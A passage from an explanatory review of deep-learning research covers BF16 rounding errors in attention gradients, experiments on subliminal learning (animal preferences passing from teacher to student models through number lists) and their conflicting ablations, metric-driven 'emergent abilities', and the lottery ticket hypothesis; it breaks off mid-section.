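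Su, who had seen similar symptoms while training Kimi K2, also objected that rounding bias does not explain why the trouble was confined to layer 2 in GPT-2 and layers 2 to 4 in K2, or why attention logits grow out of control more often with Muon than with Adam. Su concludes that architecture, optimizer and precision probably all contribute.

### A larger model with two rounding errors

Chen, Dong and colleagues described a similar failure in *Broken Symmetry in BF16 Attention* (September 2026). They trained a 450-million-parameter transformer on 50 billion tokens using FlashAttention-3, a newer version of the software, without qk-layernorm. Training looked healthy for 25 billion tokens. Then the gradient grew a thousandfold, and the final loss was 0.2 nats higher than in a matched run with 32-bit attention.

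The researchers froze the model at 33.6 billion tokens and recomputed the gradient, changing only how two affected layers calculated their gradients. Every attention output and the loss stayed identical to the last bit. Luck in training could not affect the comparison, because the model did not train any further between the two measurements.

| Gradient calculation in the two layers | Median size of the whole model's gradient |
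|---|---|
| Original | 5,354 |
| Correct saved output for the first token only | 5,354 |
| Correct saved output for all tokens | 19.7 |
| 32-bit calculation | 18.2 |

Nearly all of the gradient was numerical error, and most of that came from the saved output, which confirms the route that Qiu and Yao identified. The formula −α e_T m_T also accounted for about 98% of the error in the query gradient in the worse of the two layers. On one document, a saved output accurate to 0.2% led to an error about 100 times as large as the true query gradient. When nearly all the attention is on one token, the true gradient is close to zero, so even a small error overwhelms it.

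The saved output was wrong for a different reason. To save time, the software merges two steps of the softmax, scaling the scores and subtracting the largest. It rounds the scaled maximum but not the scaled score, so the top score minus itself is not exactly zero. With scores around 50,000, typical of the worse layer, the top weight can come out as 1.0027 instead of 1. BF16 rounds this back to 1 in the weighted sum, but the total used for the final division keeps the 1.0027, so the output is 0.27% too small.

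PyTorch contributors had found this flaw in 2024 while investigating a different failure. FlashAttention-2 then gained a fix that is off by default, but FlashAttention-3 never received one. Chen and colleagues found the same errors in FlashAttention-2 when they gave it the same inputs. They did not rerun the original GPT-2 failure, so it is unclear whether the merged step contributed to it. Computing the weighted sum in 32 bits would remove either error, so this change cannot show which one was responsible. Qiu and Yao did, however, observe the biased sums directly.

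Separating the two steps again prevented the explosion, but the errors in the affected layers' query gradients were still larger than the gradients themselves. A second rounding error caused this. In exact arithmetic, the gradients dS_Tj in each row add up to zero, so any component shared by all the keys cancels out of the query gradient. BF16 rounds each dS_Tj separately, so the rounded values may not add up to zero.

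Suppose four keys have the same first entry, 65,536, and the gradients before scaling are 1 + η, −1, −η and 0, with η = 3/1,024. These gradients add up to zero, so the first entry of the query gradient should also be zero. But BF16 rounds 1 + η to 1, which leaves a sum of −η. With α = 1/8, the first entry becomes −η × 65,536 / 8 = −24. This error occurs even if the output is perfectly accurate.

Chen and colleagues restored the zero sum with a small correction after rounding, which made each training step take 4.7% longer. They then trained the model from scratch with each version of the calculation. They also tried *key smoothing*, an existing method that subtracts the average key beforehand.

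| Attention calculation | Final loss | Typical score in the worse layer at 33.6 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| FlashAttention-3 | 1.866 | 51,057 |
| Key smoothing | 1.903 | 17,272 |
| Softmax steps separated | 1.679 | 49,158 |
| Softmax steps separated, zero sum restored | 1.665 | 7 |
| 32-bit attention | 1.665 | 7 |

Comparing the third and fourth rows largely answers Su's question for this model. The two versions differ only in how they calculate gradients, and the scores became enormous in one but not the other, so rounding error helped cause the extreme attention, which in turn amplified the error. The third row also shows the danger of stopping at the first successful repair. That version's loss curve looked stable and ended only 0.014 above the best, although the gradients in the affected layers were badly wrong. Chen and colleagues ran each version only once, with the same seed,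 and the architecture was unusual, so the exact differences may not carry over to other models.

Qiu and Yao's repair did not work in this model. With their released code, training stalled at a loss of about 2.3, and Chen and colleagues stopped it after 13.2 billion tokens. When the top scores are positive and tied or nearly tied, the code subtracts twice the top score from every score. Near-ties are common once scores exceed 128, because BF16 numbers are then at least 1 apart. If the top score is 100, subtracting 200 leaves a top weight of e⁻¹⁰⁰, which is too small for 32-bit arithmetic to handle accurately, and the output becomes mostly rounding error. The repair is good evidence about the cause of the GPT-2 failure, but it does not work for every model.

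According to Chen and colleagues, the developers of Kimi K3 kept the saved output in 32 bits during training to limit rounding errors. *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (2026) describes attention software that partly compensates for its rounding near the start of a sequence.

### Other failures in low precision

BF16 can also harm training outside attention. If a weight of 1 is stored in BF16, an update of 0.001 has no effect, because the nearest BF16 number is still 1. *Revisiting BFloat16 Training* (2020) identified this rounding of weight updates as the main source of numerical error in purely 16-bit training. One remedy is *stochastic rounding*, which makes the average change correct. In this example, it would raise the weight by 1/128 about 13% of the time. Qiu and Yao's GPT-2 runs avoided the problem by keeping the weights in 32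 bits.

The problem has reappeared in reinforcement learning, where a model trains on rewards for its own outputs. A BF16 copy of the model often generates these outputs, and *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates* (2026) found that most updates never reached this copy. Unbiased rounding fixed this. Raising the learning rate recovered only part of the lost speed, and two runs collapsed.

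Coarser formats also cause failures. The Kempner Institute's *Characterization and Mitigation of Training Instabilities in Microscaling Formats* reports that training eventually became unstable with every combination of formats tested, especially in larger models trained for longer. As in Chen and colleagues' run, the gradient usually grew before the loss rose.

An explosion during BF16 training need not come from rounding. Chen and colleagues also trained an ordinary 102-million-parameter transformer at four times its normal learning rate, and it became unstable. In one run, the gradient norm peaked at 4,914. When they recomputed that gradient with 32-bit calculations in every attention layer's backward pass, the norm was nearly the same, at 4,989.

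## Subliminal learning and its conflicting ablations

A badly chosen learning rate can hide an effect even in training runs that look healthy. This has confused research on *subliminal learning*, in which a language model acquires a trait from training data with no visible connection to it. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le et al., 2025; published in *Nature* in 2026) reported the effect and suggested that it requires two models with the same starting parameters. In June 2026, other groups reported ablations suggesting that it also requires LoRA and an adaptive optimizer such as Adam. For each of these three conditions, later experiments have produced the effect without it.

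### A preference carried by numbers

*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard version of the experiment, which uses two copies of one language model. A system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation, tells the first copy, the *teacher*, to love an animal such as cats. The teacher then continues short lists of three-digit numbers, and the researchers discard every answer that contains anything except numbers in the requested format. The second copy, the *student*, never receives the instruction and trains only on the remaining answers. The researchers then ask the student for its favourite animal in 50 different ways.

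In one version of the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026), the share of answers that mentioned a cat rose from 9.5% before training to 39%.

As a control, Cloud and colleagues trained some students on numbers from a teacher without the instruction, to check that training on numbers does not itself create the preference. They also shuffled the numbers across all the teacher's answers, which kept every number but destroyed the order. This sharply reduced the effect in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano. When they paired teachers and students built on different base models, the preference mostly failed to transfer, which is evidence against the numbers containing a code for "cat" that any capable model could read.

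### A digit classifier that never sees a digit

Cloud and colleagues reproduced the effect in a small MNIST classifier with ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher trains on labelled digits, using only the first ten outputs. The extra outputs change anyway, because they depend on the same hidden layers.

The student starts from the random parameters the teacher had before training. It then learns to match the teacher's three extra outputs on images of pure noise, so it never sees a digit or a label. In Cloud and colleagues' experiment, it still classified more than half of real digits correctly, compared with about 10% for guessing.

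The toy network has no words, system prompt or concept of a cat, so the general effect does not require any of them. But the toy student is trained on the teacher's exact outputs, whereas a student language model is trained only on numbers sampled from the teacher's probabilities, so the two effects may have partly different causes.

### Why a shared start helps

Cloud and colleagues also proved that a student that starts with the same parameters as its teacher tends to follow the teacher's changes, whatever inputs it trains on. The proof is short when the student minimizes squared error.

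Let θ₀ be the shared starting parameters. Training has changed the teacher's parameters by a small amount εΔ, where Δ is the direction and ε the size. Let J be the Jacobian, a table of how strongly each output responds to each parameter on the student's training inputs. To first order, the teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by

f(θ₀ + εΔ) − f(θ₀) ≈ εJΔ

The student's loss is half the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. At θ₀ the gradient of this loss is −εJᵀJΔ, so one step with learning rate η changes the student's parameters by

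ηεJᵀJΔ

The inner product of this step with the teacher's change εΔ is

(ηεJᵀJΔ) · (εΔ) = ηε²‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

A squared length can't be negative, so the step never points away from the teacher's change. If the teacher's change was a gradient step on another loss, such as the error on digits, then to first order the student's step can't raise that loss. The student's inputs affect the step only through J, so even noise images can work.

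For example, suppose a network has one output and two parameters, with J = (1, 0.5). A teacher's change of (0.1, 0.1) raises the output by 0.15. With η = 0.1, the student moves by 0.1 × 0.15 × (1, 0.5) = (0.015, 0.0075), which is partly in the teacher's direction. But a teacher's change of (0.1, −0.2) does not change the output, so the student does not move.

The proof relies on several assumptions:

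- **The same starting parameters.** Otherwise the student's error also includes the difference between the two starting networks, which has nothing to do with what the teacher learned. The inner product can then have either sign.
- **Small changes.** The teacher has changed only slightly, and the student takes a single small step.
- **Plain gradient descent.** Adam's first step moves every parameter by about the same amount. In the example, a teacher's change of (0.1, −0.15) raises the output by 0.025. Gradient descent still moves the student slightly towards the teacher, but Adam would raise both parameters equally, which gives a negative inner product.
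- **A teacher with changed parameters.** A system prompt changes the teacher's input and leaves its parameters alone, so the proof does not directly cover the best-known experiment. Cloud and colleagues did find the effect with fine-tuned teachers too.

A shared start is therefore enough to ensure that the student's step does not point away from the teacher. The theorem does not rule out transfer without a shared start, or guarantee that the student will move far enough to change its behaviour. Kitkana and Arora (2026) found in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* that the student's gradient in the MNIST network stayed aligned with the gradient for classifying digits throughout many steps of training.

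### Resetting one layer at a time

Changing the student's starting weights normally changes all its layers at once, so a failure does not show which layers have to match. In *Learning Through Noise*, Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues (2026) instead gave new random weights to one part of the student at a time in the MNIST task, and averaged the results over 20 seeds. They called the weights behind the digit outputs the *class head* and those behind the extra outputs the *auxiliary head*.

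| Part of the student with new random weights | Accuracy on digits |
|---|---|
| None | Approaches the teacher's as the number of extra outputs grows |
| First hidden layer, second, or both | Lower, but recovers with enough extra outputs |
| Auxiliary head | Strongly reduced |
| Class head | Chance |

The two networks' hidden layers don't need to match, since the effect persisted even when the student had one hidden layer more or fewer than the teacher, or was a convolutional network. If both networks have the same auxiliary head, a student that matches the teacher's auxiliary outputs on enough noise images has to develop a similar internal representation. The student's class head receives no training, so it can use that representation only if it already resembles the teacher's trained class head.

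Giving the teacher and student identical starting parameters was not sufficient for good results either. When Brockers and colleagues made the last hidden layer very wide, the teacher still classified digits well but the student's accuracy collapsed. The student's auxiliary head had drifted during training, and when they froze it, accuracy fell much more slowly as the layer grew wider. This is compatible with the theorem, which covers only a single step and not the drift that builds up over hundreds of steps.

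In a language model, one output layer produces both the numbers and the word "cat", so researchers can't reset one head and keep the other. Brockers and colleagues expect the same principle to apply to language models but have not tested it.

### Three accounts of the signal in language models

In *It's Owl in the Numbers*, Zur, Loftus and colleagues proposed that the signal travels through *entangled tokens*. A language model has far more tokens than dimensions in its final internal state, so it can't adjust each token's probability independently. Raising the probability of "owl" may also raise that of "087". The teacher would then write "087" slightly more often, and a student that learned to do the same would also become more likely to say "owl".

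They found such links exist. Telling Qwen2.5-7B that it loves the number 23, with no fine-tuning, raised its preference for cats from 1% to 90%. But this does not show that fine-tuning relies on the same links. In a more direct test, they stopped the teacher from choosing any token with a probability below 5%, since entangled tokens are usually unlikely. Transfer of an owl preference in GPT-4.1 nano fell from 60% to about 28%. The filter also removed unlikely tokens that weren't entangled, so the drop can't be attributed specifically to entanglement.

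Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, excluded the entangled tokens from training and still found transfer, which they attributed to *divergence tokens*. Morgulis and Hewitt (2026), in *Subliminal Steering*, explain that the preceding text largely determines the next token at most positions, but at a few, several continuations are about equally plausible and the teacher's instruction determines which one it produces. Only about 5% of tokens are divergence tokens, but leaving them out of the training loss eliminated transfer. The student evidently needs these tokens, though the result does not explain what it learns from them.

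Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, address that question. They measured how the instruction to love an animal shifts the teacher's internal activity on average. The result is a *steering vector*, a fixed list of numbers that one can add to a model's activity to change its behaviour. They tested it in the teacher and then looked for a similar vector in the student:

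- Removing the vector from the teacher while it wrote its numbers, with the instruction still in place, eliminated nearly all of the transfer.
- Adding the vector to a teacher without the instruction produced numbers that did transfer the preference.
- Fine-tuning shifted the student's activity in a similar direction. Undoing the shift along that direction removed more than half of the student's new preference.

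The vector is thus an important part of the mechanism in both models, but it doesn't explain the whole effect. It also helps predict which preferences will transfer. Across 16 animals, students generally picked up preferences for those whose vectors could steer the untrained model (correlation 0.75).

This account may also connect the theorem to teachers that have only a system prompt. Adding a fixed vector to a layer's output is equivalent to changing the layer's bias, which is a parameter, so a prompted teacher behaves roughly like one with slightly changed parameters.

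The divergence-token and steering-vector accounts are compatible, since the first locates the signal in the data and the second describes what the student learns. The carrier of the signal can also vary between models. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, replaced every number in the training lists with an independent random draw from the distribution of numbers that the teacher had used to start its answers. This left no information in the order. Small Pythia models kept 40–92% of the transfer, and one-billion-parameter OLMo models kept 5–36%. Shuffling had removed most of the effect in GPT-4.1 nano, so the importance of order in one model is poor evidence of its importance in another.

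### LoRA rank and a shared learning rate

Nief and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B students on 10,000 number lists, varying the rank of the LoRA update. The table shows how often the students' answers mentioned a cat.

| LoRA rank | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat answers | 15% | 11% | 19% | 39% | 30% | 12% | 11% | 1% | 1% | 2% |

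Transfer rose and then fell as LoRA rank increased, with the peak at rank 64 for the owl preference. Full fine-tuning, which updates all the parameters without LoRA, produced no transfer. Nief and colleagues concluded that subliminal learning is an artifact of LoRA.

All of these runs used a learning rate of 0.0002, although the best learning rate depends on the rank. LoRA adds to each frozen weight matrix an update

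ΔW = (α/r)BA = (α/r)(b₁a₁ᵀ + b₂a₂ᵀ + … + b_r a_rᵀ)

where r is the rank, α is a scaling constant, and each b_i and a_i is a trainable list of numbers. Nief and colleagues set α equal to r, so the factor in front is 1. Adam moves each trainable number by roughly the learning rate at every step, whatever the rank. A rank-1 update has one term and a rank-256 update has 256, so the same learning rate changes the model's weights much less at rank 1, at least early in training. Lowering the rank therefore also slowed the training down, which is a confound.

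Feng and colleagues first reproduced the inverted U with the shared learning rate. They then tried several rates at each rank and kept the one that gave the most transfer, excluding students whose answers had become incoherent. The inverted U disappeared, and the preference now transferred most strongly at the lowest ranks and steadily less as rank rose. With 25,800 examples, a rank-1 student named cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student.

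The shared learning rate explains the weak results at low ranks, but not those at high ranks, which remained after tuning. Two further experiments count against the idea that the effect requires low-rank LoRA, which these results alone do not rule out.

The first experiment increased the amount of data. With 10,000 examples, students with ranks of 32 and above barely acquired the preference. With 500,000, students of every rank tested acquired it strongly, and so did a fully fine-tuned student. A preference for dogs needed a million examples to transfer under full fine-tuning. More training on the same data did not have the same effect. After 40 passes over 10,000 examples, high-rank students still showed less transfer than they did after two passes over 25,800.

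In the second experiment, they kept the rank high and the dataset small but added a penalty on the size of the LoRA parameters. Without a penalty, a rank-128 student trained on 10,000 examples gave no cat answers. It gave 78% cat answers with weight decay and 80% with a penalty on the parameters' absolute size. They conclude that low rank matters because it is a form of regularization, which favours simple solutions, and that the preference for cats is a simple change to the model.

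The weight-decay result does not fully separate regularization from low rank, because weight decay shrank the rank-128 update until it acted along little more than one direction, making it low-rank in practice. But with the other penalty, the update was still spread over about 21 directions, and in a fully fine-tuned student that had acquired an owl preference, it was spread over nearly 2,000. Transfer therefore does not require a low-rank update, although one makes transfer much easier when data is scarce.

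The steady decline with rank doesn't hold in every case either. Feng and colleagues also tried to transfer a more complicated trait, answering in French when a question contains a woman's name. With tuned learning rates, this trait transferred best at ranks 3 to 8. In the MNIST network, the best ranks were between 8 and 64. So an inverted U can be real when a trait needs several directions, because a rank-1 update can't represent such a trait. When the teacher had a steering vector instead of an instruction, transfer was about equally strong at every rank from 1 to 256.

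Nief and colleagues also found that their rank-8 student's preference for cats depended on the system prompt. They had trained it with Qwen's default system prompt. It gave 39% cat answers when tested with the same prompt, but 2.6% with no system prompt and 1% with a prompt that identified it as ChatGPT. Feng and colleagues used the default prompt in both training and testing, so their results don't contradict this finding.

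### Whether the optimizer has to be adaptive

Blank and colleagues reported that students acquired preferences with Adam but not with plain SGD, even when SGD reached a similarly low training loss. They traced SGD's failure to a small share of the LoRA parameters, whose unusually large gradients dominate its updates. Adam's rescaling limits the influence of these gradients.

To test this, they froze the tenth of the parameters with the largest gradients and gave all the others the same step size, based on an average of Adam's. The preference transferred, which supports their explanation and shows that the remaining parameters don't need individual step sizes. But the step size taken from Adam may also have been a better learning rate than the one used in the ordinary SGD run.

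Adam and SGD need very different learning rates. Suppose a parameter's gradient is typically 0.001. At a learning rate of 0.0002, Adam moves the parameter by about 0.0002 per step, but SGD moves it by only 0.0000002. SGD would need a learning rate of 0.2 to match that step size. Morgulis and Hewitt found that SGD transferred preferences when they raised its learning rate to 0.3 for Qwen, 1,500 times the value they used with Adam.

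| Experiment | Source of the teacher's preference | Training data | Transfer with SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank and colleagues | System prompt | 10,000 lists | No |
| Nief and colleagues | System prompt | 10,000 lists | Yes, similar to Adam |
| Morgulis and Hewitt | Steering vector | 10,000 lists | Yes |
| Feng and colleagues | System prompt | 10,000 lists, repeated 30 times | No |
| Feng and colleagues | System prompt | 100,000 lists | Yes |
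| Tang and colleagues | Fine-tuning | 10,000 lists | Yes, even with full fine-tuning |

An adaptive optimizer is therefore not necessary, but it does help when data is scarce. The two runs by Feng and colleagues in the table both took about 4,500 steps, and SGD succeeded only with the larger set of distinct examples. Adam also succeeded with the small, repeated set. The optimizer and the amount of data therefore interact, so an experiment that varies only the optimizer can lead to the conclusion that an adaptive optimizer is necessary or that it isn't, depending on the dataset.

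The first two rows still conflict. Blank and colleagues could not replicate a concurrent report of success with SGD. The dataset may explain the conflict, because Nief and colleagues found that the random seed used to generate the numbers affected transfer much more than the training seed.

### Models that do not share a start

The remaining claim is that the teacher and student must share their initialization. Two unrelated language models usually differ in their initial weights, training data, size and architecture, so comparing them can't show which difference matters. Tang and colleagues varied these factors separately, mostly in Pythia models with 160 million parameters.

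They relied partly on a public collection of Pythia models trained with different seeds. Some of these supposedly differed from the original only in their initial weights. They checked and found that the initial weights were the same, so they trained two new models with different ones. Without the check, their ablation would not have removed the shared initial weights as intended.

They fine-tuned teachers to prefer a particular animal, then trained students on numbers the teachers generated. For each setting, they also trained a control student on numbers from a model without the preference. They then measured how likely each student was to complete phrases such as "My favorite animal is the" with the preferred animal.

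Most students of unrelated teachers barely changed, so an average could have hidden a real effect in a minority of runs. The test therefore counted *exceedances*, students that gave the animal a higher probability than any control student did. If the controls ranged from 1% to 4%, for example, only students above 4% would count. Randomly swapping the labels of students and controls 20,000 times showed how many exceedances chance alone would produce.

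For each exceedance, they also calculated the gain over the control trained with the same settings. The table shows the median of these gains, in percentage points.

| Teacher and student | Share of runs that exceed every control | Median gain among those runs |
|---|---|---|
| **Pythia** | | |
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
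| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| **OLMo** | | |
| Same model | 86% | 9.6 |
| Same initial weights, different training texts | 37% | 2.1 |
| Different initial weights, same training texts | 48% | 3.4 |
| Both different | 37% | 2.5 |
| **Other pairs** | | |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

Every row contains far more exceedances than chance would produce. Pythia models that differed in both respects produced 5,010, while 95% of the random relabellings gave 586 or fewer. Transfer therefore doesn't require a shared start, but it is usually much weaker without one. The medians of 35.3 and 0.8 understate the difference because the first leaves out 3% of its runs and the second leaves out 81%. A few unrelated pairs showed strong transfer, with gains of up to 61 points. In Pythia, however, the strongest results between different models often came from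 training the student so long that its general language ability declined.

"Initialization" can mean the random weights before pretraining or the parameters a student has when it starts training on the teacher's outputs. The theorem requires the teacher and student to match in the second sense. Two models that start pretraining from the same random weights but read the data in a different order end up with different parameters, so only the "same model" rows meet the condition. The fall from 35.3 to 6.0 points when only the data order changes fits the theorem well. In OLMo, changing the initial weights alone weakened the effect less than changing the training texts alone, so the random starting weights don't seem to have a special role.

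Feng and colleagues found a similar gap between larger models. They trained Llama and Qwen students on a million number lists from a Qwen teacher instructed to love cats. The Qwen students named cat in 57–80% of answers. The Llama students did so in a few percent, up from none of 1,000 answers before training.

Tang and colleagues also tried *on-policy distillation*, in which the student writes ordinary text and learns to match the teacher's probabilities for each next token. Same-model pairs had no consistent advantage in this setup. But those probabilities include the ones for animal names, so the student can receive a direct hint even when no animal appears in the text. Tang and colleagues removed animal names from the loss in a version that used only the teacher's ten most likely tokens at each position. Almost nothing then passed from a 160-million-parameter Pythia model to a 410-million-parameter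 one, but some transfer remained between copies of the same model. A shared model may therefore matter most when the signal is unrelated to the meaning of the words.

A failure to transfer can also come from either the teacher or the student. In tests on snapshots from Pythia's pretraining, the numbers generated by a snapshot at 85,000 steps changed later snapshots more than they changed that snapshot itself. Testing the numbers only on the snapshot that generated them would have underestimated what they could transmit.

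### Retuning each ablated condition

Changing one setting and holding the rest fixed measures the effect of that change within a particular recipe. The inverted U correctly describes students trained at a learning rate of 0.0002. But the claim that an effect *requires* LoRA or Adam covers every recipe without them, so a single success without them refutes it, and failures support it only as far as the researchers have searched. Nief and colleagues ran about 10,000 experiments, but repeating the comparison with more animals or seeds at the same learning rate could not have revealed the effect of changing it.

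Retuning also requires choosing what to optimize. Feng and colleagues chose the learning rate with the most transfer at each rank. That is the right way to find out whether a given rank *can* transfer a preference, but developers would not normally choose a learning rate that way. When they instead picked the rate with the lowest loss on number lists held back from training, transfer of cat and dolphin preferences still declined with rank, but owl and dog preferences barely transferred at any rank. Someone who tuned only for loss might have concluded that owl and dog preferences don't transfer at all.

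Matching the training loss does not replace tuning, since the SGD students of Blank and colleagues had a low loss but no new preference. A fair comparison requires searching a wide enough range in each condition that the best value does not lie at its edge. A search around Adam's usual learning rate of 0.0002 would never reach the 0.3 that worked for SGD. Each condition should also get the same number of attempts, because the best of 20 runs tends to look better than the best of five even if the setting makes no difference. Retraining the chosen configurations with new seeds then gives an estimate free of this selection bias.

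## Objections to studying puzzles in small settings

Controls and careful tuning make a small experiment more reliable, but they don't answer critics who doubt that the puzzle was worth studying. Some puzzles may come from how researchers scored their models, some hardly occur in practice, and some are not unique to deep networks. Even when a puzzle is real and important, its cause in a small model may differ from its cause in a large one.

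### Puzzles created by the measure

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability *emergent* if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models. Many such abilities seemed to appear suddenly at a certain size. In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the suddenness usually comes from the scoring. (Schaeffer also led the linear-regression study of double descent.)

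Suppose an answer has L tokens and counts as correct only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, then

exact-match accuracy = p^L

The table shows the result for answers of ten tokens.

| Per-token accuracy | Exact-match accuracy | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.11 | 2.0 |
| 0.85 | 0.20 | 1.5 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 | 1.0 |
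| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.5 |

Per-token accuracy rises by the same 0.05 at each step, but exact-match accuracy gains 0.09, then 0.15, then 0.25. Small test sets make the rise look even more abrupt. A model that answers one question in 1,000 correctly has a 90% chance of scoring zero on a test of 100 questions.

Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on the GPT-3 family, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. They kept the models' answers fixed and changed only the score, in effect ablating the measure. Exact-match accuracy jumped with model size, but the number of token edits needed to correct an answer fell smoothly. With more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance on exact match. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two all-or-nothing scores. The researchers also created sudden "abilities"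 in image networks by choosing a strict enough score. All-or-nothing scoring can therefore produce a jump by itself, but other things may produce one too.

One reply is that some abilities stay flat and then improve even under smooth scores. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) compares models by their pretraining loss instead of their size. On four of 12 benchmarks, models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters all performed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2. On two of the four, the multiple-choice exams MMLU and C-Eval, the turning point remained when the researchers measured the probability of the right answer, which is continuous. The flat stretch therefore seems to be real, although performance climbed gradually after it instead of jumping.

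*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin et al., 2025) found jumps of a different kind by training small transformers on addition with hundreds of random seeds. The models trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and were tested on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the runs fell into two clusters, one that could add the longer numbers and one that mostly could not. The clusters remained when runs were scored by the highest loss on any token of the answer, a measure with no threshold. As models grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually. If that share goes from 40% to 60% between two sizes, the most common result changes from failure to success, and a researcher who trains one model per size may well see a sudden jump.

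The same split appeared in a pretrained language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, after its last attention layer and output layer were reset to random weights. Eighty such versions were trained on news text mixed with MMLU questions. When MMLU made up 10% of the mixture, some versions scored near zero and others scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. Their losses also fell into two clusters. Most of this difference comes from learning to give answers in the required format, so it is weaker evidence of sudden gains in knowledge.

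A smooth measure can also mislead, because the total loss may fall smoothly when a hundred skills each appear abruptly but at different times. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, grouped examples whose losses changed together and found breakthroughs that were not visible in the overall loss. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) describes a language model whose validation loss fell smoothly while its performance on phrases went through clear transitions.

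Given the metric objection, researchers should improve their measurements before looking for a cause. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends using a continuous score, separating easy examples from hard ones, varying the prompts, and looking for internal measures that change before the visible jump. Grokking passes much of this test, since Nanda and colleagues found that test loss drops suddenly and that internal changes precede the drop. For large language models, *Understanding AI from the Inside* concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all, and that it is unclear which jumps reflect a change in mechanism.

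### Puzzles that rarely occur in practice

Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, accept that double descent and grokking are real but doubt that they matter to people who train networks for practical use. Double descent generally does not appear when developers compare language models of different sizes, perhaps because regularization removes it. Grokking occurs mostly on small arithmetic datasets, and researchers who induced it on other data usually did so by starting with much larger weights than normal. Jeffares and van der Schaar make the same objection to the lottery ticket hypothesis, the claim that large networks contain small trainable ones. Yet by June 2025 the papers that introduced these three puzzles had 7,272 citations in total.

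They mainly distinguish *narrow ad hoc hypotheses*, which fit one puzzle after the fact and predict nothing else, from *broad explanatory theories*, which concern general questions such as how error depends on model size. To illustrate the first kind, they rounded the parameters of some networks and counted how many were prime. The count tracked test performance in examples of both double descent and grokking.

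An ablation would probably rule out the prime-number theory, because researchers could change the count by adjusting many parameters slightly and check whether test error changed. But an explanation that passes such a test can identify a real cause that operates in only one toy model, so researchers also need to ask what else the explanation predicts.

Jeffares and van der Schaar propose several changes in research practice:

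- **Shared examples.** Researchers would catalogue puzzles with reusable code, so that rival explanations face the same set-up.
- **Preregistration.** They would record a hypothesis and a planned analysis before running the experiment. This would suit ablation studies well, since someone who tries 50 ablations can otherwise report the five that fit.
- **Negative results and replications.** Journals and conferences would give them more credit.
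- **A stated purpose.** Each study would explain early on how its puzzle bears on a wider question, such as generalization or robustness.

One reply is that nobody can foresee which explanations will prove useful. Jeffares and van der Schaar answer that such forecasts are noisy but better than chance, and that funders and researchers already make them. Their own examples suggest that the forecasts may be very noisy. The two credit research on grokking with exposing the numerical instability in the softmax, which few people would have expected from a puzzle about modular arithmetic. Their objection also doesn't apply to every small-scale study, because some examine failures that have interrupted real training runs, such as diverging attention logits.

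### The lottery ticket hypothesis

The lottery ticket hypothesis shows how much a small-scale result can change in larger networks. It starts from *pruning*, which deletes weights from a trained network. Pruning can often remove over 90% of the weights without harming accuracy, but the remaining network is usually hard to train from scratch.

Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, proposed that a large random network contains a small subnetwork that could have learned the task alone. Let θ₀ be the starting weights and m a mask, a list of ones and zeros that keeps some weights and deletes the others. The hypothesis is that a mask with few ones exists for which training from

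m ⊙ θ₀

matches the full network's test accuracy in at most the same number of steps. The symbol ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. They called such a subnetwork a *winning ticket* and searched for one as follows:

1. Train the full network from θ₀.
2. Delete the 20% of weights that are closest to zero.
3. Reset the surviving weights to their values in θ₀ and train again.
4. Repeat the last two steps.

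Seven rounds of pruning leave about 21% of the weights, and 15 rounds leave about 3.5%. In a small MNIST network, tickets with 21% of the weights reached their lowest validation loss 38% sooner than the full network.

The decisive training ablation kept the ticket's pattern of connections (the mask) but drew new random starting weights. At the same size, these networks took 2.5 times as long to train as the tickets and ended up half a percentage point less accurate. The ticket's performance therefore depends on its starting weights as well as its pattern of connections.

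Larger networks gave mixed results. In VGG-19, an image classifier with 20 million weights, the procedure failed at the usual learning rate of 0.1, where tickets did no better than the same pruned networks with new initial weights. It succeeded at that rate once Frankle and Carbin added a warm-up. Gale, Elsen and Hooker (2019), in *The State of Sparsity in Deep Neural Networks*, then tested the procedure on a translation transformer and ResNet-50, a classifier for the large ImageNet collection of photographs. They could not train either pruned network from scratch to the accuracy of a network pruned during training.

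Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, found a likely reason. They trained two copies of a network from the same starting weights but with the training data in different random orders. They then moved in a straight line from one copy's final weights to the other's and measured the error along the way:

barrier = highest error on the line − average error at the two ends

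A network counted as *stable* if the barrier was below two percentage points. The small MNIST network was stable from the start. In the larger networks, error along the line rose to the level of random guessing. The table gives test accuracy for full and pruned networks.

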